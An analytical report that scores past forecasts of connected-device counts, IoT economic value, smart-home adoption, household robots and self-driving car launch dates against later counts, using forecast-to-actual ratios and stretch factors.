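| December 2013 | Gartner | 26 | IoT | 2.2 | 12% |
| August 2014 | ABI Research | 40.9 | All, wireless only | 1.9 | 10% |
| November 2014 | Gartner | 25 | IoT | 2.1 | 13% |
| November 2015 | Gartner | 20.8 | IoT | 1.8 | 12% |
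| 2016 | Cisco | 26.3 | All | 1.2 | 4% |
| 2016 | IHS Markit | 30.7 | All | 1.4 | 8% |
| February 2017 | Gartner | 20.4 | IoT | 1.7 | 15% |

All ten forecasts were too high. With each forecaster weighted equally, the average log error is 0.95, so the typical forecast was about 1.9 times the count. The Brookings compilation lists eight totals for 2020, ranging from 26 to 200 billion with a median of 50 billion. These totals cover different sets of devices, but even the lowest was above the 21.7 billion connected devices of all kinds that existed that year. Brookings thought the numbers from Intel and Cisco were probably among the most credible.

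Forecasts got closer to the count as 2020 approached, but mainly because the error had less time to grow. Gartner's growth multiplier was about as wrong in 2017 as in 2013. Cisco's 2016 forecast is the clear exception.

A forecast's score can change considerably if the forecast is compared with a count of different devices. Cisco's *Internet of Things (IoT)*, a later web page, gives 50 billion as the size of the Internet of Things alone. By 2025, IoT Business News was describing 50 billion as an early expectation for *cellular* IoT devices. Dividing the web page's figure by 11.7 billion would suggest that the forecast was 4.3 times too high, but the original forecast, which covered more than the Internet of Things, was 2.3 times too high.

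Gartner is harder to score because it seems to have counted more generously than IoT Analytics. It expected 14.2 billion connected things in 2019, according to *Here are some IoT trends for year 2019 to watch*, but IoT Analytics counted 9.5 billion. If that gap came entirely from definitions, Gartner's 2013 forecast was about 1.5 times too high rather than 2.2. Gartner's own later figures suggest that definitions do not explain the whole error. In 2014 it forecast 11.8 billion business devices and connected cars for 2020, but by August 2019 it expected only 5.8 billion enterprise and automotive devices (Gartner, 2019). Most of Gartner's 2015 cut seems to come from cars. The 2014 forecast had a separate line of 3.5 billion for them, which disappeared the following year while the total fell by 4.2 billion.

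Gartner's forecast for phones, tablets and PCs was too low. Its analyst Peter Middleton expected about 7.3 billion of them in 2020, according to Fierce Network's *Gartner*, but IoT Analytics counted about 10 billion phones and computers. This error partly offsets Gartner's other forecast, which was too high, so the two add up to 33.3 billion devices of all kinds, only 1.5 times the count.

In August 2015 IHS forecast more than 75 billion devices by 2025, according to AIwire (2015). The 21.1 billion IoT devices plus roughly 10 billion phones and computers make about 31 billion, so the forecast was about 2.4 times the actual total. Over ten years that is an error of 9% a year, the same as for Cisco's 2011 forecast.

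### Growth rates and starting figures

Cisco forecast that the number of connected devices would grow from 12.5 billion in 2010 to 50 billion in 2020, or about 15% a year. It grew to 21.7 billion, or about 6% a year. The forecast increase was 37.5 billion and the actual increase was 9.2 billion, so the growth ratio, which is the forecast increase divided by the actual one, is 4.1.

Evans also predicted 25 billion devices for 2015. Cisco later put that year's figure at 16.3 billion, so the forecast was 1.5 times too high after less than five years. If the error grew by the same factor over the next five years, the forecast would be about 2.35 times too high by 2020, and it was actually 2.3 times too high. By 2016, anyone who compared Cisco's two publications could therefore have predicted the 2020 error almost exactly.

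It is less clear that 12.5 billion was the right starting point. Evans describes starting with 500 million devices in 2003 and doubling the number every 5.32 years, a rate that researchers in China had measured for the growth of the internet. This gives 1.25 billion devices for 2010, a tenth of the figure Evans used, and fewer than 5 billion for 2020. Evans attributes the 12.5 billion to the rapid growth of smartphones and tablets. Doubling 12.5 billion at the same rate gives 46 billion for 2020, which Evans probably rounded to 50 billion.

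Another firm, IMS Research, put the 2010 total at about 5 billion. If that was right, the growth rate Cisco forecast was nearly right too, because four times 5 billion is 20 billion. But growth from 5 billion in 2010 to Cisco's 16.3 billion in 2015 would have been 27% a year, followed by a sudden drop to 6%. Starting from 12.5 billion gives steady growth of 5% to 6% a year, which is more believable. Either way, the 2010 estimates were so far apart that 2020 forecasts built on them could differ by a factor of 2.5 even if they assumed the same growth rate.

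### When the total will reach 50 billion

The forecasts of 50 billion connected devices are still unresolved. Ericsson made its forecast 10.7 years before its target date, the end of 2020. By December 2026, 16.7 years have passed since the forecast, so its stretch factor is at least 1.55. Cisco's is at least 1.6.

IoT Analytics expects 39 billion IoT devices in 2030 and more than 50 billion by 2035. In 2020 it described the market for phones and computers as nearly saturated, at about 10 billion devices. If the number of phones and computers stays the same, the total including IoT devices will pass 50 billion around the first half of 2031. The stretch factors would then be about 2.0 for Ericsson's forecast and 2.1 for Cisco's.

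This estimate depends on a forecast by a firm that has been wrong before. If IoT devices grow by 8% a year from 2025 instead of the expected 13%, the total will not reach 50 billion until 2034, and the stretch factors will be about 2.2 and 2.4. At either growth rate, reaching 50 billion will have taken at least about twice as long as forecast.

### Ericsson's defence of its "vision"

In January 2020 the connectivity firm Eseye said that the world had about 9 billion connected devices, not 50 billion. Rogerson (2020), in *Why was the IoT vision so drastically wrong?*, asked Ericsson and Cisco for an explanation. Cisco did not reply. Stephen Carson, Ericsson's strategic marketing manager, said that Eseye had counted only phone subscriptions and that the total was nearly 23 billion. Carson also said that the 50 billion had been a vision, not a prediction, and that Ericsson had begun making proper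 predictions only in 2015.

Carson is right that the 2010 press release uses the word "vision", but the vision had a date and a number, and the headline read "50 billion connections 2020" without that word. The fairest entry records the type as "vision" and still gives the score. Leaving Ericsson out of the average in the previous table only lowers the typical ratio from 1.93 to 1.86.

Carson said Ericsson's forecast missed because it assumed nearly everyone would have about ten connected devices, which turned out to be true in many rich countries but not in Africa and other poorer regions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the world averaged about 2.8 devices per person. Africa had about 1.3 billion people in 2020, so ten devices each would have raised the total by at most 13 billion, to about 35 billion.

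The claim that Ericsson's predictions since 2015 have been "basically right" holds up better. IEEE Spectrum reports that Ericsson expected 28 billion devices by 2021, which was about 1.3 times the actual number if it included phones. Ericsson also corrected an even larger error with little publicity. Hunn reports in *Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion* that it cut its forecast of cellular IoT devices in 2020 from about 20 billion to about 1.3 billion. Carson's figure for January 2020 was 1.7 billion, so the original forecast was about 12 times the actual number and the corrected one was slightly too low.

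### IoT Analytics against its own count

The comparisons so far set one firm's forecast against another firm's count. IoT Analytics has published both for 2025, using its own definition of an IoT device:

| Forecast made | Billions of IoT devices in 2025 | Ratio to the 21.1 billion counted |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2018 | 21.5 | 1.02 |
| January 2020 | 28 | 1.33 |
| November 2020 | 30.9 | 1.46 |
| September 2024 | about 21.4 | 1.01 |

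The seven-year forecast was almost exactly right, and the five-year forecast was nearly 50% too high. In between, IoT Analytics forecast 8.3 billion devices for the end of 2019, which was 13% too low (a forecast-to-actual ratio of 0.87). Its *IoT 2019 in Review* gives the actual number as 9.5 billion and attributes the higher total to strong sales of smart-home devices, more cellular connections than expected, and rapid growth in China. The Economist Intelligence Unit's *The IoT Business Index 2020* (2020) gives the forecast as 8.5 billion, but IoT Analytics' own figure is the better one to use.

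IoT Analytics then raised its forecast for 2025, citing China, home and personal devices, and a new type of low-power network for equipment such as meters. The 2018 forecast had required growth of about 17% a year from the 7 billion devices in IoT Analytics' *IoT 2018 in Review*. The November 2020 forecast required 21% a year from 11.7 billion, and actual growth was about 12%. IoT Analytics seems to have treated one or two good years as the new trend. By 2025 it was reporting softer demand than expected in China and fading momentum for one of the main low-power networks, which weakened two of its reasons for the increase.

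In January 2026, IoT Analytics (2026) repeated its estimate of 21.1 billion for 2025 but lowered its growth figure for the year from 14% to 13%. The firm could still revise the estimate, as it did for 2020, but a revision of similar size would not change which forecasts did well.

### Economic value

The number of connected devices does not measure how useful they are. In 2015 the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that the Internet of Things could create between $3.9 trillion and $11.1 trillion of economic value in 2025. The estimate includes benefits to consumers that nobody pays for, so it is not a measure of revenue or GDP.

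*The Internet of Things* (Chui, Collins and Patel, 2021), McKinsey's follow-up, used the same method to check progress. The 2015 model had implied a value of $1.1 trillion to $3.6 trillion for 2020. Chui and colleagues put the value captured at $1.6 trillion, which they describe as the lower end of that range. This is generous, because $1.6 trillion is the top of their new range for 2020, and the bottom, $0.74 trillion, is below the entire 2015 range. They also lowered the range for 2025 to between $2.8 trillion and $6.3 trillion.

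Slower adoption accounts for 75% of the cut at the top of the 2025 range, and the rest comes from smaller benefits where people did adopt the technology. Chui and colleagues found that, in general, the technology was good enough. In factories, which McKinsey expected to produce the most value, 70% of manufacturers had not got beyond pilot projects. McKinsey's *IoT value set to accelerate through 2030* (2021) lists five obstacles:

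- organisations did not change how they worked;
- products from different suppliers did not work together;
- installation was expensive and often needed custom work;
- buyers worried about hacking;
- buyers worried about privacy.

Cars were partly an exception, because technical as well as legal problems made self-driving harder than McKinsey had expected. The home was the only setting where McKinsey raised its estimates for both 2020 and 2025, mainly because people bought devices such as robot vacuum cleaners faster than expected.

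McKinsey advises companies on adopting these systems, so it has an interest in concluding that the technology works and that customers need to reorganise. Its figures for 2020 are also much less reliable than a count of devices, because they come from a model that relies on experts' estimates of adoption and impact. But the Economist Intelligence Unit also found slow adoption, using a survey of executives that the chip designer Arm sponsored. Its score for companies' use of IoT in their own operations, on a scale of 0 to 10, rose only from 4.25 in 2013 to 4.34 in 2017, but reached 6.82 by 2020. In 2017 the Unit had correctly forecast faster progress within three years.

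McKinsey's newer estimate for 2030 is $5.5 trillion to $12.6 trillion. If value grows steadily towards that range, it will reach the bottom of the original 2025 range around 2027, a stretch factor of about 1.25, and the top around 2029 or 2030, a factor of about 1.4. Both factors would be better than those for the 50 billion forecasts, but they depend on the newer estimate being accurate.

### What experts told Pew in 2014

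The Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts whether the Internet of Things would have "widespread and beneficial effects on the everyday lives of the public" by 2025 (quoted in Latin Post, *Pew Research Survey Says 'Internet of Things' by 2025*, 2014). They invited more than 12,000 people between November 2013 and January 2014, and nearly 1,600 answered this question (Pew Research Center, *The Internet of Things Will Thrive by 2025*, 2014). FedScoop reports that 83% said yes, and that the respondents chose to take part and were not a representative sample.

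The 83% is the share of respondents who agreed, not a probability, so it has no Brier score. If every respondent had thought the outcome 60% likely, 100% would have agreed. The question also had no rule for deciding whether the forecast came true. The majority was right on a loose reading, since 21.1 billion devices is more than two per person and many owners find them useful. A strict reading would also require the benefits to be widespread, and no one set a threshold for that in advance. Most of the devices were connected but not intelligent. IoT Analytics estimates that under 1% had a dedicated AI chip in December 2025, although some of the rest rely on software running elsewhere.

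Janna Anderson of Elon University, who helped run the survey, told IEEE Spectrum that people who market the technology, or whose income depends on enthusiasm for it, were more likely to make enthusiastic predictions.

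## Scoring forecasts of the smart home

McKinsey raised its estimates of economic value only for the home, but one forecast about homes missed by a wider margin than almost any forecast of a world total. Household forecasts are also harder to score, because few forecasters defined a smart home and the surveys that could check the forecasts count different things.

### Gartner's 500 devices

In September 2014 Gartner forecast that by 2022 a typical family home in a rich country could contain more than 500 smart devices (*A Typical Family Home Could Contain More Than 500 Smart Devices*, 2014). Gartner counted a device as smart if it had some sensing and intelligence and could communicate, even if it did not control anything or act on its own.

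The average US household had 22 connected devices in 2022, down from 25 a year earlier, according to Deloitte's *Consumers Benefit From Virtual Experiences, but Need Help Managing Screen Time* (2022). Gartner's forecast was therefore about 23 times too high. Gartner made it a little more than eight years ahead, so its yearly growth multiplier was 46% too high, compared with 9% for Cisco's forecast of 50 billion connected devices.

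The two counts are not exactly comparable. Deloitte included phones, laptops, wireless headphones and fitness trackers, as Telecompetitor's *Connected Devices Have More Than Doubled Since 2019* (2021) explains, but survey respondents may forget small devices such as leak sensors. A family home also holds more devices than the average household, but even if it held three times as many, the forecast would still be more than seven times too high. Gartner hedged its forecast with "could", and the text of its press release also gives a softer figure, "several hundred". If that means 300 devices, the ratio of forecast to count is 14.

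Simple arithmetic would have exposed the problem in 2014. Two months later, Gartner forecast 25 billion connected things worldwide in 2020. Fifty million homes with 500 devices each would account for all 25 billion, and the United States alone has more than 130 million homes.

Gartner reasoned that adding a sensor and a radio to a household object would eventually cost about $1, so price would rarely stop anyone. The rest of its press release has held up much better. Gartner predicted that large appliances would hold back growth for at least a decade because people seldom replace them, that the technology would stay fragmented through 2020, and that many consumers would see little value in it. The analysts kept their number even though they had listed most of the reasons it would be wrong.

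BetaNews' *Gartner makes the silliest claim yet regarding Internet of Things adoption* (2014) mocked Gartner's headline claim at the time, citing a survey in which most consumers had never heard of the Internet of Things.

### The share of homes with a connected device

The same BetaNews article reports a more modest forecast from August 2014 by Acquity Group, part of the consultancy Accenture, that 69% of consumers would own a connected device for the home by 2019.

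Whether this came true depends on what counts as a device. Deloitte found smart home devices in 66% of US households in 2021, which is close to the forecast. Parks Associates, which surveys American households about technology, reported that nearly two-thirds of internet households had at least one smart device in 2025. But the firm's *Hot Housing Innovations At CES Reimagine Smart Energy Use* gives 42% for "smart home devices", presumably a narrower list. The firm estimates that 91% of US households have internet, so its two figures come to roughly 60% and 38% of all households.

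None of these counts reaches 69%, so on a strict reading the forecast has taken at least twice as long as Acquity predicted. If any connected gadget in the home counts, the forecast has probably come true, because about 66% of US homes used an internet streaming device for the television in 2024, and that figure excludes homes whose only connected gadget is a speaker or a doorbell.

### Smart speakers and voice shopping

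Smart speakers, which answer spoken questions and can switch other devices on and off, are the cleanest test. In March 2018 OC&C Strategy Consultants forecast that the share of US homes with one would rise from 13% to 55% by 2022, according to *Voice Shopping to Reach $40 Billion in U.S* (2018). The market-research firm Juniper Research forecast that more than 70 million US households would have one by the same year, as quoted by the advertising trade body IAB (2018). Seventy million was about 55% of US homes at the time, so one firm may have borrowed from the other, and the two forecasts are best treated as one.

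The best outcome figure comes from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which surveys homes about their energy use. According to EIA's *Electronics in U.S. homes, by number of household persons, 2024* (2026), 47.1 million of 132.5 million homes (36%) had a smart speaker. OC&C's forecast of 55% was 1.5 times as high, even though the EIA figure is for two years after the forecast's target date. OC&C expected the share to rise from 13% to 55%, which is 1.9 times the actual increase.

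Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports a higher figure from Parks Associates, half of US internet households, but this includes smart displays. That is about 60 million homes, still short of the forecast 70 million, which may never be reached. TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecasts that worldwide shipments of speakers and displays will fall 6% this year, partly because people now talk to assistants on their phones.

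OC&C also forecast that US shopping by voice would grow from $1.8 billion in 2017 to $40 billion in 2022. There is no reliable total to compare with this, but OC&C's own figures show how much spending per shopper would have had to grow. In 2017, 13% of homes had a speaker, 36% of owners shopped with it and each of those shoppers spent $300 a year, which comes to about $1.8 billion. With speakers in 55% of homes and the same share of owners shopping, each shopper would have had to spend about $1,500 a year to reach $40 billion. With the 47.1 million homes that actually had speakers in 2024, and shopping habits unchanged, the total would be about $5 billion. Even that may be too high, because other surveys from the time of the forecast found fewer than 36% of owners shopping by voice.

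Amazon's newer figures do not show how much people buy by speaking to its assistant, Alexa for Shopping. Constantin (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* that more than 400 million customers used the assistant in the year to October 2026. US users spend 50% more per order than non-users, but that may be because keen shoppers are more likely to try it.

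### A robot in every home

*A Robot in Every Home* (Gates, 2007) set no date for household robots, so it is a vision and has no stretch factor. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, is often remembered as having promised such robots, but he wrote that no one could say "when—or even if" the robotics industry would take off, and went only as far as "we may be on the verge of a new era". The urgency came from the headline of the Guardian's report on the article, *Gates says day of the home-help robot is near* (Randerson, 2007).

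Gates correctly expected most robots to be specialised machines that look nothing like people, and he thought we might not even call them robots. Only about two million personal robots were in use in 2004, whereas manufacturers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

These robots do only a small part of the work Gates described, which included cleaning floors, folding laundry and looking after a bedridden mother. Of the 20.1 million consumer robots in the previous year's count, 97% were for domestic tasks and only 536 were for care at home, according to IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025). Humanoid robots are not yet doing the rest. About 7,000 full-size ones were sold in 2025, and institutions and companies bought most of them to develop AI models,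 according to CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026).

The IFR's sample of suppliers changes every year, and the federation warns against comparing editions. Its 2026 release reports 37% growth, which implies about 25 million robots in 2024, but the 2025 edition reported 20.1 million.

Gates also quoted a forecast by the Japanese Robot Association that the personal robot industry would be worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025. If the 34.2 million robots were the whole market, they would have had to sell for nearly $1,500 each on average to reach $50 billion. Most robot vacuum cleaners cost much less, so the forecast was probably too high, though perhaps not by the huge margins seen in other forecasts.

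South Korea's communications ministry wanted a robot in every household by 2020, according to We Make Money Not Art's *In 2020, every Korean household will have a robot*. The robots would cost $1,000 to $2,000, clean rooms, watch the house and read to children. The New York Times' *In a Wired South Korea, Robots Will Feel Right at Home* (2006) put the target date between 2015 and 2020, and Gates put it at 2013.

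For 2020, the government planned to support the distribution of 1,500 robots in manufacturing and in services such as care (Moon, 2020, *Government Supports Distribution of 1,500 Robots for Manufacturing and Service Industries*). No country is close to having a robot in every home.

The Korean ministry had earlier set a target of 10 million "digital homes" by 2007, out of 14.3 million households, IT World Canada reported. The owner of a digital home could control appliances and other devices centrally, from inside or outside the house. That definition is much stricter than owning one connected device, and a surveyor could have checked whether a home met it.

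The scores are as follows.

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast or target | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | South Korea (target) | Robot in every household by 2020 | Not met | Stretch at least 1.4 |
| 2007, quoted by Gates | South Korea (target) | Robot in every household by 2013 | Not met | Stretch at least 2.8 |
| 2007, quoted by Gates | Japanese Robot Association | $50 billion a year by 2025 | 34.2 million robots sold | Probably too high |
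| August 2014 | Acquity Group | 69% of consumers with a connected home device by 2019 | 38% to 66% of US homes, 2021 or later | Ratio 1.05 to 1.8 |
| September 2014 | Gartner | 500 devices per family home in 2022 | 22 per US household | Ratio 23 |
| By spring 2018 | OC&C and Juniper | Smart speakers in 55% of US homes by 2022 | 36% in 2024 | Ratio 1.5; stretch at least 1.7 |
| March 2018 | OC&C | $40 billion of US voice shopping in 2022 | No comparable total | Not scored |

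The two Korean rows describe the same ambition, and the date a collector happens to find doubles the score.

### Single devices and whole homes

The common claim that homes that run themselves did not arrive holds up better than the claim, often made alongside it, that single-purpose connected devices spread widely. In February 2026, 35% of US adults said they had a smart speaker, but only 18% had a smart doorbell, 13% a robot vacuum cleaner and 11% a smart thermostat, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026). Only the speaker was anywhere near common, although Pew counted doorbells, vacuum cleaners and thermostats only if the owner said they had AI features, so simpler connected models are missing.

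The evidence on whole homes is starker. In the EIA survey, half of the homes with a smart speaker (23.7 million) did not use it to control any device. About 10% of all homes (13.7 million) used one to control lighting, and about 6% (8.2 million) used one to control temperature. All of this is remote control, because someone who says "turn off the lights" still decides when the lights go off.

Robot vacuum cleaners are an exception, because they finish a job without anyone steering them. But the job is narrow, takes place on a flat floor, and does little harm when it goes wrong. Household devices have become autonomous one chore at a time, and together they have not produced a house that manages itself.

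### Why homes did not start running themselves

A house that manages its own heating, lights and locks needs many devices that work together. In 2014 most smart home products used proprietary technology, and Gartner expected that households would need gateways and adapters to connect them. In December 2019 Amazon, Apple, Google and others began work on Matter, a shared standard that lets products from different makers work together. The first version came out in October 2022, too late to affect how any of the forecasts for 2022 turned out. Parks Associates' *Smart home growth continues as Matter and AI drive ease of use* (2026) credits Matter with making products easier to use. The hardware is still catching up. Amazon did not put a smart home hub into the Echo Dot, one of its most popular speakers, until October 2026.

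Owners then have to keep the devices working. If a house had the 500 devices Gartner forecast, and half of them ran on a battery that lasted two years, the owner would change 125 batteries a year, more than two a week. Gartner mentioned the demand for batteries, but as a benefit to battery manufacturers. Deloitte found that 31% of people with 20 or more devices at home felt overwhelmed by the devices and subscriptions they had to manage, more than twice the rate among people with fewer than ten.

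Failures also become more frequent when devices depend on each other. If an evening routine uses five devices and each works 98% of the time, the whole routine works about 90% of the time and fails roughly three evenings a month. A doorbell that works 98% of the time would fail less than one day a month.

Each device saves its owner very little in return for this upkeep. A smart bulb, for example, saves a walk to the switch. Remote-controlled switches and dimmers had been on sale for years by 2014, and Gartner observed that few people other than enthusiasts cared for them. The larger benefits were supposed to come from devices working together, but a household had to buy and set up most of the devices before seeing any of those benefits.

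Replacement is also slow. If washing machines last 12 years and every new one were smart from today, only about 42% of homes with a washing machine would have a smart one after five years. Ownership of smart washers rose from 7% to 9% in the year to late 2025, and Parks Associates suggests that people replacing old machines may explain the increase. Parks Associates' *The connected home has entered its replacement era* (2026) reports an average of 17.8 connected devices per US internet household, including phones and laptops, with only slight growth in recent years.

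The last obstacle is paying for the assistant. OC&C assumed in its forecast that owners would shop through their speakers, which would have given the makers a reason to keep improving the assistants at their own expense. Without that income, a maker has to charge for the assistant or fund it from other income. Amazon does the latter for most users. Its rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, is free for Prime members, according to *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026).

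### Assistants rebuilt on language models

Alexa+ runs on generative AI, so people can speak to it in ordinary sentences and ask for several things at once. It has increased use. Amazon (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of customers use "the new Alexa experiences" and talk to Alexa two to three times more than before. Rijo (2026) reports in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* that conversations on Fire TV, Amazon's television system, have nearly doubled.

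These figures come from a seller and are weak evidence about homes. Only 47 million American homes had a smart speaker of any brand in 2024, so a count in the hundreds of millions must include many people who live in other countries or use the assistant on phones, televisions and the web. The assistant is spreading, but sales of the speakers that were supposed to control the house are falling.

The smart home mostly does not act without being asked. Amazon's announcements describe people asking for more complex things. Its newest Echo Studio speaker has a camera that can recognise a box of cereal and help the owner reorder it, which falls well short of the forecast fridge that would order milk by itself. At the launch of Alexa+ in Japan, an Amazon manager said Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion smart home actions there in a year (*生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*, 2026). But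 the examples were spoken requests, such as turning on the air conditioning, and the older assistant had handled them.

The clearest case of a home adjusting itself unasked is the demand-response programme, in which an electricity company turns down the heating or cooling in customers' homes when the grid is under strain. These programmes have little to do with language models. One in five US homes with a smart thermostat takes part, according to Parks Associates' *One in five homes with a smart thermostat are now enrolled*. That is perhaps 2% of all US homes. Another 13% of homes with a smart thermostat used to take part but have left.

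## Scoring promised dates for self-driving cars

Forecasts about cars usually name a year and an event, so they are easier to score than forecasts about homes. The best-known collection is a slide with 20 predictions, most of them by car and technology executives. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) dates the slide to 27 March 2017. By January 2026, the dates of 18 predictions had passed, and Brooks counts none of those 18 as met.

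### The 20 predictions on Brooks's slide

The slide appears to reproduce *Autonomous car forecasts*, a running list of predictions that the website Driverless Future took from news stories. The list is a fair source because the site collected the predictions before anyone knew how they would turn out. The two predictions not yet due seem to be Uber's forecast of a driverless fleet by 2030 and an insurance expert's forecast that autonomous cars would populate US roads between 2028 and 2032.

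The 18 predictions that have come due came from about 14 organisations, so they are not 18 separate failures. Ford has three entries on the website's list, and Audi, Nissan and Tesla have two each.

Some also promised less than the slide suggests. Nextgov's *A Timeline of When Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* (2017) describes Toyota's "autonomous" car for 2020 as one that could join and leave a motorway and change lanes without the driver's input. The list says Carlos Ghosn, then head of Nissan, promised driverless cars by 2020, but VentureBeat quotes him as saying "2020 for the autonomous car in urban conditions, probably 2025 for the driverless car". Nissan missed both dates.

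On a loose reading, six of the 18 came true:

| Speaker | Prediction | What would have to count |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Holman, General Motors, 2016 | Most of the industry expects self-driving cars on the road by 2020 or sooner | Waymo's 2019 taxis in Chandler, Arizona, some with nobody at the wheel |
| Johann Jungwirth, Volkswagen, 2016 | First self-driving cars on the market by 2019, not necessarily Volkswagens | The same taxis, although only approved riders could use them |
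| Mark Fields, Ford, early 2015 | Fully autonomous cars on the market within five years, not necessarily Fords | The same taxis |
| Wolfgang Epple, Jaguar Land Rover, 2014 | Fully autonomous driving at Jaguar and Land Rover within ten years | Waymo's Jaguars in San Francisco, which run on Waymo's software |
| Dieter Zetsche, Daimler, 2014 | Cars that need no human, perhaps without a steering wheel, could be available by 2025 | Free rides in Zoox's vehicles for people who had applied |
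| Anthony Foxx, US Transportation Secretary, 2015 | Driverless cars in use all over the world by 2025 | Taxis in some American and Chinese cities |

None of the speakers' own organisations built the system that fulfilled the prediction. Holman, Jungwirth and Fields had predicted only that somebody would build one. Daimler had already backed away from Zetsche's date. In November 2019, its new chief executive announced a "reality check" because making the cars safe had proved harder than expected.

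The other 12 fail on any reasonable reading. For example, the start-up nuTonomy planned fleets of self-driving taxis in ten cities by 2020, and the suppliers Delphi and Mobileye promised a Level 4 system that many carmakers could buy by 2019.

### Promises for 2021

Three of the clearest promises, all for 2021, date from the second half of 2016. Ford announced its "intent" to have a high-volume Level 4 car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride-hailing in 2021, according to the press release in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016). The word "intent" makes this a target. Ford never put the car on sale or into service, and in 2022 it shut down Argo AI, which it had funded to develop the software.

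In an essay dated 18 September 2016 (Krisher, *Exec*, 2016), John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years and that private car ownership would "all-but end in major U.S. cities" by 2025 (Zimmer, *Lyft Co-Founder*). Zimmer had a stake in being believed because Lyft had partnered with General Motors to build the fleet.

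Anthony Foxx, who had no cars to sell, said in November 2016 that autonomous vehicles would be operating across the country by 2021, and that families would walk out of their homes and call one to take them to work or school. Rozsa (2016), in *"The Jetsons" comes to life*, also quotes him as saying that his daughter, who would turn 16 in 2021, would not have a driving licence because she would use a service.

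Waymo's 2018 plans were specific enough to score in more than one way. In March it said it would add as many as 20,000 Jaguar I-PACEs "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips a day (Waymo's *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018)). Jaguar Land Rover (2018) said more precisely that the cars would be built in the first two years of production. Two months later, Waymo agreed to take up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans, having received only 600 so far (Fortune 2018). Waymo gave no date for completing that order.

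The table scores these promises as of 5 December 2026. Each promise is due by the end of the year the speaker named, and "the next few years" counts as five years.

| Made | Speaker | Promise | Date named | Outcome | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Self-driving cars available to everyone | 2017 | Taxis in some US cities | At least 2.8 |
| August 2016 | Ford | High-volume Level 4 car in ride-hailing | 2021 | Abandoned | At least 1.9 |
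| September 2016 | Zimmer | Most Lyft rides autonomous | September 2021 | Not met | At least 2.0 |
| September 2016 | Zimmer | Private car ownership nearly over in major US cities | 2025 | Not met | At least 1.1 |
| November 2016 | Foxx | Families across the country can call a driverless car | 2021 | Ten US markets by February 2026 | 1.8 loosely; at least 2.0 strictly |
| March 2018 | Waymo | 20,000 Jaguars and a million trips a day | About 2023 | Roughly 3,500 Jaguars; over 70,000 trips a day | At least 1.7 |
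| May 2018 | Waymo | 62,000 minivans | None | 4,488 vehicles of all makes | None; at least 14 times too high |

The minimums are close to 2 partly because of when they were calculated. Any five-year promise from 2016 that is still unmet scores about 2 in late 2026, whether the event is a year away or will never happen, so these scores do not show that such events typically take twice as long as forecast. Paul Christiano's bet on ten cities, also from 2016, scored about 1.4, but it required much less than Zimmer's or Foxx's forecasts.

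Waymo's 2018 plan overestimated both the number of cars and how many trips each would make. A million daily trips from 20,000 cars is 50 trips per car, or about two an hour around the clock. Waymo's current half a million trips a week from 4,488 cars is about 16 a day each, and at that rate 20,000 cars would carry only about 320,000 trips a day. The Jaguar figure in the table comes from Brooks, who reports that Waymo had 1,500 of the cars in May 2025, had stopped taking deliveries from Jaguar, and was building 2,000 more with the supplier Magna. Waymo said "up to", so it didn't promise the full numbers, but observers at the time took them seriously. Lee (2025), in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, recalls believing then that the technology was on the verge of large-scale commercial use.

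### Elon Musk's moving date

Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla, has given dates for self-driving cars more often than anyone else, so his statements show how one person's forecast changes over time. The table lists five of them, again using the latest date each allows.

| Made | What Musk expected | Date named | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Owners can sleep in the car and wake up at their destination | October 2020 | 6.0 years |
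| September 2015 | Fully autonomous Teslas are ready | End of 2018 | 3.3 years |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | 1.2 years |
| April 2019 | One million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | 1.7 years |
| October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | 0.2 years |

If a forecast is on track, the date stays the same and the lead time shrinks by a year every year. Musk's first three dates did better than that, moving almost three years earlier in the two years between his first and third statements. But in the nine years from October 2016 to October 2025, the date slipped by eight years, from the end of 2017 to the end of 2025. His statements between 2020 and 2023 fit the same pattern, because each time he expected Tesla to solve the problem before the end of that year.

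Musk went from promising self-driving cars in six years to promising them in a few months, but their actual arrival did not get closer at the same rate. Anyone who took the shrinking lead time as evidence of progress would have been misled for most of a decade.

The promises also shrank from a million robotaxis anywhere to 500 in one city, and by November 2025 Musk was talking about doubling a fleet of about 30. Because the promises describe different things, an average of their scores would not mean much. Brooks found the 2015 forecast still unmet in January 2026, which gives it a stretch factor of at least 3.1. The factor for the million robotaxis is at least 4.5. In 2014 and 2015 Musk also allowed extra time for regulators to approve the cars, and adding the longest delay he mentioned to the promised date lowers the 2015 minimum to 1.6.

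### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter), but 13 according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). By mid-October, Waymo had opened its service to anyone in 13 cities, so the other two may still have had restrictions.

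Waymo has published these figures for paid rides per week:

| Date | Paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "Over half a million" |

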